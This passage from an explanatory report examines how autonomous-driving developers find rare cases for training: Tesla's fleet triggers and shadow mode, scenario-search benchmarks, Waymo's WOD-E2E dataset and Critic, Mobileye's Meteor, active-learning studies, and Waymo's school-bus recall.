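The ODD description can also differ from the conditions the car drives in. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish between the conditions engineers designed a system for and those it meets in use, but leave measuring the difference to future research. If a car sometimes drives in fog but its ODD description omits fog, a dataset with no fog can still score 100%.

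A score below 100% can be acceptable, since some combinations, such as rain inside a tunnel, hardly ever occur. But when a possible combination is missing from the data, the team knows what to look for next.

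## How do fleets find rare cases worth training on?

Once a company knows that a condition is missing from its data, someone has to find examples in recordings that are almost entirely uneventful. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's robotaxis drive millions of miles a week, far more than people could watch. Companies therefore run a data loop, in which they deploy a model, record its failures and oddities, label them, retrain the model and deploy it again.

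Fleets start selecting data in the vehicle. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) explains that recording everything and filtering it later leads to excessive storage and labelling costs, while filtering on board reduces both and saves bandwidth. But nobody can later search for data the car didn't keep.

### One turn of the loop

Tesla gave an unusually detailed account of its loop in 2021, in a conference talk by Andrej Karpathy, then its AI chief. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) and Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* both summarise the talk. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* adds an example from Karpathy's team, stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Together they give roughly these steps:

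1. Engineers notice a weakness. In the example, the boxes that the software drew around partly hidden stop signs flickered.
2. They write a trigger, a rule or small model that runs in customers' cars and picks out moments worth recording. Here they used existing images to train a detector for hidden stop signs and sent it to the fleet.
3. The cars upload whatever matches. Tesla received tens of thousands of new images.
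4. Large networks, too slow to run in a car, label the recordings, and people check the results. These networks can use the whole video, so a frame in which the sign is clear can help to label an earlier one in which leaves hide it.
5. Engineers retrain the model with the new examples and turn its old mistakes into tests for later versions.
6. The new model runs in "shadow mode", which means that it runs silently in customers' cars without controlling them. Tesla compares its output with the older network, the radar and what the driver does. Disagreements supply material for the next round.
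7. When the results are good enough, Tesla releases the model.

Tesla went through seven rounds before the 2021 release. The resulting dataset had a million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects.

Step 5 includes tests because retraining can fix one behaviour and break another. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, calls this a "whack-a-mole problem". In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) explained that the company replays recorded failures with newer software in a simulator. In one case, a car passed too close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the replay, the newer software steered wider. Such replays help prevent known failures from returning, but they can't reveal a failure that nobody has recorded.

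### What makes a car start recording?

By 2021 Tesla had 221 triggers, all written by hand. Some checked for contradictions, such as two cameras disagreeing about an object. Others checked for situations engineers expected to be difficult, including tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. A patent application by Karpathy, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a small classifier that scores an intermediate result of a neural network already processing the sensor data. This should need little extra computing power, because the larger network has already done most of the computation.

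Tesla has disclosed less detail since then, but the approach seems similar. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) lists explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. The comparison suits Tesla's current software, a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera video directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers can check whether the driver did what the model would have done, even without labelled objects.

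That kind of disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong, since both choices may have been safe. A team can narrow the search by focusing on dangerous moments. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes triggers for emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters, which capture the near misses that Liu and Feng wanted in training data. Some systems also keep recordings where the model is uncertain, a form of active learning.

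Fleets can also compare what a car perceived while driving with a slower, more thorough analysis done afterwards. Motional, a self-driving company, uses this method to find objects that the car missed. When it expanded to Santa Monica, Motional also encountered many pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its data from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore had lacked.

### Searching by description

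Once recordings are in a database, engineers can search them for more examples of a problem. Many systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of an image, video or text. A model learns to give matching pictures and descriptions similar embeddings. To search for "pedestrian carrying a surfboard", the software turns the phrase into an embedding and returns the clips whose embeddings are closest to it. The search is fast because the software can calculate the clips' embeddings in advance.

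Embeddings are less reliable for finding movement. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested several search methods with 10,000 descriptions and 1,000 short driving logs. Each method had to decide whether the described event occurred, when, and which road users were involved. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method finds the right objects and follows them for exactly the period described.

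| Method | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Keep every object of the type named in the description | 19.2 |
| Compare embeddings of images and text | 17.2 |
| Have a language model write a search program | 50.1 |
| The same program with perfect object tracks | 64.8 |
| Best entry listed from the 2025 competition | 53.4 |

The embedding method did slightly worse than a method that used only the type of object from the description. It used cropped images of one road user at a time, so it had little information about movement or other traffic. *TraVEL* (2026) addresses this weakness by training an embedding model on captioned driving videos, and reports particularly clear gains on searches about motion.

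The language-model method broke each description into simple functions. For "cars accelerating while changing lanes", it would combine functions for finding cars, acceleration and lane changes. It failed when a description needed something its 28 functions couldn't express, such as the weather. Even with perfect tracks, its score was well below 100, so faulty tracking didn't cause all the errors.

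*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added functions that use a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, to check details such as traffic lights and road surfaces. These and more robust motion functions raised the validation score from 24.0 to 31.5. The final system scored 36.4 in the competition, and the winner scored 38.5. These scores probably aren't comparable with those from 2025. A simple program-writing baseline scored only 22.1 on the 2026 validation set despite using a newer language model, which suggests a harder task or stricter scoring.

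Search errors are a bigger problem when an event is rare, because false matches can far outnumber real ones. The 2026 winner had a balanced accuracy of 77% at deciding which logs contained a described event. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching logs found and the share of other logs rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Suppose both shares are 77% and an event occurs in 100 of a million logs. The search finds 77 of the 100, along with about 230,000 logs that don't contain the event. A stricter search would return fewer false matches but miss more of the real ones, so a person or another model still has to sort through the results.

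### How rare are Waymo's "long-tail" scenes?

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's public dataset for end-to-end driving, from 4,021 20-second segments of scenes such as a scooter falling in front of the car or a flock of birds. To find these scenes, they searched Waymo's logs using rules for categories such as construction, cyclists and debris, and used Google's Gemini model to look for particular unusual objects.

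To estimate how rare such scenes are, they ran the automated search on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. It selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of what the search found, which gives the published figure of 0.03%.

That is roughly one mile in 3,000, so someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. These scenes are far more common than Koopman's dangerous surprises, which occurred once per million miles. The 0.03% covers all the categories together, so any one kind of scene may be much rarer. It excludes scenes that no search rule matched.

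Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. Their own dataset had the highest average ratings, including about 93 for its rarest tenth. This is a consistent way to compare datasets, but the ratings are a model's judgement of front-camera images and don't measure how often the scenes occur.

To score driving models, human raters rated three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model gets a path's full rating if its plan stays close enough to that path, and fewer points as the plan moves further away. Its score for the scene is the best of the three results, with a minimum of 4. Six models with detailed reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still listed methods with scores of 7.84 and 7.86 among the ten best published results.

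An average near 8 doesn't show that a model can handle rare scenes, because the model could score 10 in two-thirds of them and the minimum of 4 in the rest. In one internal test, training on the rare segments raised a baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more camera views then raised it by another 0.08. The training set had only 2,037 segments, though, so this result is weak evidence of what a company could achieve with its full archive.

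### One cycle of Mobileye's Meteor

Most of the methods so far need a person to decide what to look for. Mobileye wants to automate that decision with Meteor, a system of AI agents announced in May 2026. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says it works with millions of hours of driving, and that more than eight million vehicles send the company data every day. Meteor's index contains embeddings of clips, frames and individual objects. A vision-language model also describes each clip in about 120 words and rates features such as visibility and rarity.

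Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an example that begins with a detector failing to recognise partly hidden people:

1. Meteor examines a failure on the training data and proposes a cause. Its hypothesis is that the detector expects to see a head, torso and legs, and gives too little weight to a person when some of these are hidden.
2. It writes searches for similar cases, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".
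3. It searches the database, reorders the results and chooses the most informative.
4. It runs the detector on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and treats the failure as reproducible.
5. It sends the examples to the detector as training data. If there are too few real ones, a generative model can produce more.

The check in step 4 can show that a group of scenes is difficult without showing that Meteor has found the reason. Partly hidden people are harder to detect than people in full view, so almost any hypothesis that retrieves them could pass. Comparing equally hidden people with and without visible legs would test this explanation better.

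Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the training objective "scenario boosting". Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, whereas scenario boosting tries to improve the worst scenario:

min over θ of [ max over s in S of E( ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers and S for the set of scenarios. G(s) supplies variations of scenario s, each with an input x and a correct answer y. The model's answer is f_θ(x), ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the variations.

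Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 in ordinary scenes and 1 in scenes with a fallen motorcyclist, which make up one scene in a million. Eliminating the loss in the motorcyclist scenes would reduce the overall average by only 0.000001, so ordinary training gives them almost no weight. Scenario boosting would start with them because their loss is highest.

Averaging within each scenario limits the effect of bad labels. If training targeted the single worst image, one wrongly labelled image could dominate the training. Among 1,000 correctly handled variations, that image would have a tiny effect on the average.

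The objective covers only the scenarios in S, which in practice are those Meteor can name and find examples of. With one labelled picture of a person in a yellow raincoat, Meteor might identify the problem and retrieve many more. If all the labelled training data came from dry days, Meteor might have no failure to start from. Mobileye's two posts explain the method but don't report error rates from before and after using Meteor, so they don't show how well it works.

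### Waymo's automated critic

A robotaxi has no driver whose actions can be compared with the model's. Waymo instead uses an AI model called the Critic to look for poor driving on the road and in simulation. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law and how comfortable the braking feels. Waymo said in August 2026 that this lets its engineers focus on the most complex edge cases. The company also finds problems through feedback from riders and local communities.

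Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company generates better ways of driving through events the Critic flags and uses these alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the changed software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fix worked, and releases it only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. A large version of the Critic would be too slow to review all the driving, so Waymo trains smaller versions to imitate it.

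Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic are all based on the same underlying model. If that model represents a situation incorrectly, the car may handle it badly, the simulator may portray it wrongly and the Critic may not flag the problem. The driving software could then still end up "grading its own homework", which Waymo says might happen without a good Critic. Rider complaints are valuable here because they don't depend on the model.

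Waymo also reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That figure reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps and operating limits, so it doesn't show how much the loop contributes.

### What the loop can't notice

A trigger fires only on something that engineers thought to detect or that produces a measurable disagreement. When someone asked Karpathy whether Tesla could write triggers automatically, he replied that general triggers wouldn't represent the actual kinds of error correctly. A person had to realise that tunnels might be difficult. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes using language models to generate triggers. That should make triggers quicker to write, but a model can also miss cases that need one.

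A system that relies on disagreement could easily miss the yellow-raincoat failure. If the software labels a person standing on the pavement as a sign, an older network trained on the same dry-weather data could make the same mistake. The driver would continue straight ahead, as the new model would have done, so the system would find no disagreement. The error may become visible only when someone in a yellow coat steps into the road and the driver brakes. Checking the model's uncertainty may not help either because, as Koopman notes, machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

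Recordings of some events also never reach the company. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter about Tesla's crash data that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. The letter concerns safety statistics, but a training system that relies on the same connection would lose its recordings of those crashes too.

Meteor has another blind spot because it sets aside failures it can't reproduce. Mobileye says the aim is not to chase "black swan" events, which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. This avoids wasting effort on faulty labels and freak images, but a failure can look unrepeatable only because the database contains no second example.

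Two million hours at an average of 30 mph would be 60 million miles. If the database contains one example of an event that happens once per 100 million miles, there is about a 55% chance that it contains no others. In Koopman's second imaginary system, with its 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, the same database would contain about 60 surprises, almost certainly all different. Meteor could discard all of them as black swans, even though surprises as a whole happen once per million miles. To avoid this, it would have to group them under broader descriptions or generate realistic variations.

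A team can estimate how much its triggers miss by also uploading a random sample of clips that set off no trigger and having people review them. If reviewers find nothing important in 10,000 such clips, there could still be up to 3 missed events per 10,000, by the rule of three. For a fleet recording a million clips a day, that could mean up to 300 missed events a day. The random sample also lets the team estimate the missing mass for the whole fleet, which it can't do with clips chosen by triggers.

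### Can anyone list the whole tail?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Koopman argues that edge cases are, for practical purposes, infinite in number and that companies have realised they can't catch them all. Other developers seem closer to Koopman's position. Waymo calls it "impossible to find every edge case on the road", and Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as saying that the tail is so long "that most people can't grasp it".

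The disagreement depends partly on what "enumerable" means. In mathematics, an enumerable list can be endless. If every scenario has a short description, someone could in principle write the descriptions down one after another, but the list may be too long to finish. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word phrases. Even if only one in a trillion described a real driving hazard, there would be 100 million hazards to check.

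Koopman's examples include Halloween, chairs left in parking spaces, and students running across a busy road from their bus just before class. Each is easy to name afterwards, which supports Mobileye's view that language is a useful way to organise failures. But they also depend on local customs and even the time of day, so it seems unlikely that anyone could think of all such cases beforehand. Mobileye's evidence for its claim is a small gallery that includes an aeroplane on a road and passengers spilling out of a bus. The gallery shows that Meteor can find varied cases, but it doesn't show that the supply is running out.

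Mobileye's argument is stronger if one description covers many kinds of event. Training on people with hidden legs might help with people behind car bonnets, under blankets and in long coats. Developers could then need far fewer fixes than there are situations. Elluswamy makes a bolder claim about generalisation: that Tesla's first self-driving software for China had no Chinese training data. But human supervisors could step in during rare events, as they could in the driving behind Tesla's crash figures.

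Mobileye could test its claim by publishing how many new classes of failure Meteor finds in each million hours of fresh driving. It would have to keep the rules for naming classes constant, because broader names would lower the number without progress. It could also test whether fixing one class improves performance on related cases that Meteor never retrieved. If new classes kept appearing at the same rate and fixes rarely helped with related cases, Koopman's view would be the better guide.

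## Does active learning select the rare samples that matter?

Triggers and searches can collect millions of unlabelled images from a fleet, but people can label only a small part of them. Active learning uses the model's own outputs to choose which images people label next. This is attractive for rare events because those outputs can be uncertain when an image shows something nobody has thought to name.

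The usual version is pool-based. It starts with a small labelled set L, a large unlabelled pool U and a limited labelling budget:

1. Train a model on L.
2. Run the model on every image in U and score how much each image is likely to teach it.
3. Choose a batch of high-scoring images.
4. Have people label the batch, and move it from U to L.
5. Retrain the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

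### Four ways to score an image

Let p_c be the probability that a model gives to class c. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when the model gives one of them 100%, and 1 bit when it gives each 50%.

Two other scores need an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same data but start from different random numbers. The models tend to agree where the data settle the answer and may disagree where the data contain little that is relevant. One measure of disagreement is the variance of the N models' scores s_j around their mean s̄:

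V = (1/N) Σ (s_j − s̄)²

Mutual information, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), starts with the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄ and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(p_j)

Core-set selection looks for variety instead of uncertainty. If f(x) is the network's embedding of image x, the method chooses the unlabelled image that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour:

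x* = the x in U with the largest value of [ min over z in L of ‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ]

It then treats x* as labelled and looks for the next image, so it is unlikely to pick ten nearly identical video frames.

### Two images with the same entropy

Suppose four models estimate the probability that each of two images shows a pedestrian. The first image is too blurred for anyone to tell. The second is a sharp picture of a person carrying a surfboard, and the training data contain no examples of this.

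| Image | Four estimates | Entropy of the average | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Surfboard | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both images, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Each model's entropy is 1 bit for the blurred image, which gives a mutual information of 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and 0.47 bits for the surfboard image, which gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A label for the surfboard image would correct two of the models, while a label for the blurred image would be little better than a guess.

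Variance also separates the two images, but core-set selection might not, because a blurred image can be far from every labelled image too.

### NVIDIA's test against human experts

Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) reported an early large-scale trial at NVIDIA in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. They first simulated active learning on 847,000 already labelled images. They started with 100,000 random images and used an ensemble of six detectors to choose 200,000 more. They measured performance with a weighted form of mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections.

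| Selection method | Detection score | Objects in the chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.4 | 3.7 million |
| Mutual information | 75.3 | 4.8 million |
| Entropy of the detected boxes | 75.7 | 7.1 million |

Choosing the images with the lowest mutual information gave a score of only 68.0, so the measure is informative. But active learning also picked images with more objects. The best method selected almost twice as many objects as random sampling, and people have to draw a box around each one, so counting images understates the labeling work it requires.

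In a separate test over three rounds, active learning's lead over random sampling shrank from 3.2 points at 300,000 images to 0.3 at 700,000. Some shrinkage was inevitable because both methods had by then used most of the same pool.

The team then compared active learning with selection by human experts. It wanted to better detect pedestrians and cyclists at night, who were scarce in its training data. An ensemble of eight models ranked 2 million night images, and the system took the top 19,000, alternating between the two classes. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand. The team held back a tenth of each set for testing and trained on the rest along with the original data. The table shows the gain in points over the original model.

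| Class | Test images | Experts' selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | From both sets | +1.4 | +5.9 |
| Bicycle | From the experts' set only | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Person | From both sets | +0.7 | +3.3 |
| Person | From the experts' set only | +1.3 | +1.4 |

The paper's headline claim of up to four times the improvement relies on the combined test, in which active learning had chosen half the images. On the half chosen by the experts, active learning was about 40% better for bicycles and about equal for people. That half may favour the experts, so the true advantage probably lies between the two results. The paper also didn't test a random selection of 19,000 night images, so it doesn't show how much either method improves on random selection.

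The new models did about as well as the old one on the team's original test set. Haussmann and colleagues concluded that this test set did not capture all real-world conditions. A team with only this test set would have seen no benefit from either selection.

### Rare objects and hard objects

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, based Waymo's selection method on the difference between rare and hard objects. They call an object rare if the model is uncertain because it has seen too few similar ones, and hard if the scene itself is ambiguous, for example because another vehicle hides most of the object. In the terms of the two-planet example, uncertainty about rare objects is epistemic, so more labels can reduce it, while uncertainty about hard objects is aleatoric.

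They tried two ways to find rare vehicles. One took the variance of five detectors and discarded objects more than 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer laser-sensor points. The other estimated how common each object was. It compressed the detector's embedding of the object to ten numbers, x, and used a generative model to estimate their probability density p(x). The rareness score was

r = −log p(x)

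The researchers kept the labels for 10% of Waymo's public training data and hid the rest. Each method could then select 1,268 of the remaining tracks, about 3%, to be labelled. A track follows one object through a recording. The researchers used vehicles longer, wider or taller than 7 metres as a stand-in for rare ones.

| Selection method | Share of large vehicles among chosen tracks |
|---|---|
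| Random | 2.6% |
| Ensemble variance | 13.7% |
| Ensemble variance without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Density | 30.6% |
| Density without hard objects | 31.9% |

Discarding the hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles that the ensemble found. When this selection was labelled by hand and everything else automatically, average precision on large vehicles rose from 43.6 to 57.1, compared with 60.2 when all the data was labelled by hand. The researchers also tried using the hidden labels to find the detector's mistakes. This method mostly chose difficult objects, which did not help the model, so choosing what to label by the detector's errors can work poorly even when all the errors are known.

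The results for pedestrians were much weaker. On the rarest 5%, as ranked by the density model, average precision was 3.8 with random selection, 6.0 with the new method and only 11.1 with every label in the dataset. With every label, average precision across all pedestrians was 75.7. Even perfect selection from this pool would therefore probably have left the detector poor at recognising unusual pedestrians.

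"Hard" objects can also be important. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the filter discards objects that the car may need to detect. If more labels won't help the car detect them, the developer needs another remedy, such as a better sensor or a lower speed.

### Where results stand now

Recent studies show that selection can help, but no score performs best in every case. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, found that selecting samples by plain entropy beat random sampling by up to 7 points on two driving datasets. Giving uncommon classes more weight and correcting the model's overconfidence or underconfidence improved results by up to another 2 points.

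Unlike Waymo's team, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found no benefit in favouring epistemic over aleatoric uncertainty, and suggest this was because their test images also contained ambiguous objects. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Waymo's filter used distance and sensor readings, while Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues used the model's own estimates of ambiguity. They also measured performance across all objects, whereas Waymo's team measured it on rare ones.

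Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, tested selection methods on images from roadside cameras, using three different detectors. These are their average precision scores at medium difficulty:

| Selection method | BEVHeight | BEVSpread | BEVDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Entropy | 36.7 | 32.4 | 31.7 |
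| Core-set | 30.4 | 32.9 | 29.1 |
| Their own method | 38.3 | 35.7 | 32.8 |

Entropy-based selection clearly beat random sampling with one detector but did worse with another. Core-set selection did worse than random sampling every time. The proposed method first selects images in which the model can estimate distances confidently, then chooses among them to balance the classes and vary the positions of objects. It discards extreme outliers, which avoids wasting labels on images that wouldn't help training but could also remove the rarest cases.

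Results also depend on whether a method selects whole images or single objects. *IDEAL-M3D* (Meier, Günther and colleagues, 2025) tested both on KITTI, a driving dataset. Selecting the single objects with the lowest confidence gave a score of 8.9, against 13.5 for random objects, because it kept picking distant vehicles. When people labelled every object in the chosen images, the same rule scored 14.2 and random selection 13.0, presumably because those images also contained useful nearby vehicles. A method that selected varied objects scored 16.2. Among whole images from Waymo's dataset, however, most methods did about as well as random selection.

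The most thorough comparison is *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 7,500 models to outline organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. All the active methods beat plain random sampling, but none reliably beat random sampling aimed at the relevant parts of the body. In scans with 15 labelled organs, models trained on actively selected data sometimes completely missed small organs such as the adrenal glands, which did not happen with targeted random sampling.

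A simple method can therefore work better when people can name the rare class and find examples with little effort. A specialist can easily find an adrenal gland in a scan, but it is hard to search millions of clips for a fallen motorcyclist.

The group's follow-up, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method that did generally beat targeted random sampling across 24 settings. The method divides two-thirds of the budget equally among the classes that the model predicts. It also adds random noise to the scores, reducing it each round, so early choices are more varied. It worked on four new datasets without adjustment.

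In other fields, random sampling can do as well as active learning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found no significant advantage in training language models on preferences with active selection, which required about 20 times as much computation. Small gains also need repeated trials to confirm them. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that reported results for random sampling have differed by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings.

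### How a rare case can escape selection

Uncertainty scores can't reveal an error that the whole ensemble makes confidently. Suppose all four models in the earlier example give a person in a yellow raincoat a 1% chance of being a pedestrian. The entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the variance and mutual information are zero, so the image falls to the bottom of the ranking. Core-set selection may miss it too if the network's embedding places yellow coats among the road signs. Waymo's method also can't rank objects that the detector has missed.

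A large vision model trained on other data might detect the person. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) uses such models to propose objects in aerial and satellite images, but warns that these models add noise and duplicates.

Conversely, a high score may come from a bad image or label. The rarest vehicles in Waymo's data included boxes that people had labelled wrongly. Checking such labels is useful but uses up budget without adding a rare vehicle. Mao and colleagues also compared training on images that people had judged clear with training on ambiguous ones. With the same budget and mix of classes, detectors trained on the ambiguous images were worse at detecting cars and pedestrians, even though the labels came from the original dataset, whose annotators could check other views.

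Active learning also has a cold-start problem, because a model that has seen few examples gives unreliable scores. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), a study of blood flow, random selection was best with up to 32 training samples, and active selection was best with 64 or 128. In *Benchmarking Active Spot Selection for Cost-Efficient Spatial Transcriptomics* (2026), which predicts gene activity in breast-cancer tissue, active methods beat random selection in 4 of 16 comparisons with 10% of the data labeled, and in 12 of 16 with half labeled.

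The cold start can last a long time for rare events. Mao and colleagues began with 500 labelled images. If a condition appears in one image in 10,000, a random starting set of that size has only about a 5% chance of including it. The medical benchmark didn't have this problem because its starting set included at least two examples of every class. That is sensible for comparing methods, but someone had to name and find every class before the test began.

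Active learning can't select an image that isn't in the pool. If a condition appears in one night image in 10 million, a pool of 2 million independent night images has an 82% chance of lacking it.

### What selection contributes to a claim of sufficiency

Active learning reduces the labelling needed to fill a gap that a team already knows about. If a condition appears in one track in 10,000, labelling 19,000 random tracks would yield about two examples. Waymo's density score increased the share of large vehicles about twelvefold, and the same increase here would yield about 22 examples. The gain could be much smaller for other conditions, but it might give a model enough examples to learn from.

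A team can't easily measure this saving in its own project. It would have to label a second, randomly chosen set for comparison, which would use up the money that active learning was meant to save. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox". Teams therefore have to rely on published benchmarks, whose rankings can be unstable. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues ranked five methods on 100 subsets of the same test data, the order was completely reversed on some subsets.

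The scores also can't show when a dataset is sufficient. Suppose that after ten rounds, mutual information is close to zero for every image left in the pool. The models may have learned everything the pool can teach them, or they may all be making the same mistakes. Labelling a random sample of the remaining images can help distinguish these cases, but it can't reveal conditions missing from the pool.

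NVIDIA's experiment supports the claim that its new data improved detection of cyclists at night, because the team knew about that weakness and tested for it. The experiment provides no evidence about weaknesses nobody had noticed, such as poor detection of people in yellow raincoats.

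## Can missing cases be staged or generated?

A team that knows its fleet has never recorded a particular kind of event can try to create examples of it. The team can stage the event with real vehicles, build it in a simulator from 3D models and programmed behaviour, or generate it with a world model. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to an action such as braking.

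Staging an event produces real sensor data, and the organisers can repeat it until they have enough examples. But staging is slow, nobody can safely stage the most dangerous events with real people, and the recordings contain only what the organisers thought to include. One attempt took place in a parking lot in Austin, Texas, after Waymo's robotaxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses.

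### Waymo's school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while students were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

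Waymo explained the cause in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could wrongly treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

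The Austin Independent School District (ISD) counted more passes. Its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the passes came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the correction, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. But by 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, according to CBS News.

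The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when buses carry students. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply, and Waymo refused to do so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, since School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total number of illegal passes in the district at a little over 7,000 a year. But nobody can use these counts to check Waymo's comparison without knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus.

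In early December, the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered Waymo the use of the district's buses and parking lot. According to School Transportation News, Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and the tests lasted four hours. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. The district's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January. Koopman's warning that retraining may fail refers to this effort and cites a Wired report of March 2026.

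### Was missing data the problem?

The case is weaker evidence against staged data than it first appears. Four hours with two cars is a small collection, and it isn't clear whether Waymo retrained its software on the recordings before the later passes. Waymo also blamed the original fault on a conflict between two aims, not on a failure to recognise buses, and more pictures of buses in a parking lot wouldn't necessarily resolve that conflict. Tech Brew points out that encounters with school buses are too common to count as edge cases in the usual sense.

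At least one later pass had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped as it should, although better training might have made it confident enough not to send the query.

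Koopman speculates that bad behaviour is hard to train away in end-to-end systems. That could explain some of the other passes, but neither the recall report nor the January incident provides evidence for it.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess the correction and find out what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

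That means the correction did not end the passes, but it may have made them less frequent. The fault was active for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA's investigation continued for much longer afterwards, so most incidents could fall in the later period even at a lower weekly rate. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

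Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Austin's earlier rate would have produced about 30 citations in 20 school weeks, so if Waymo is right, its cars have probably improved a great deal. New data, a changed rule, better remote assistance or something else could explain the improvement. The NTSB may establish the causes, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

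### Replay and closed-loop simulation

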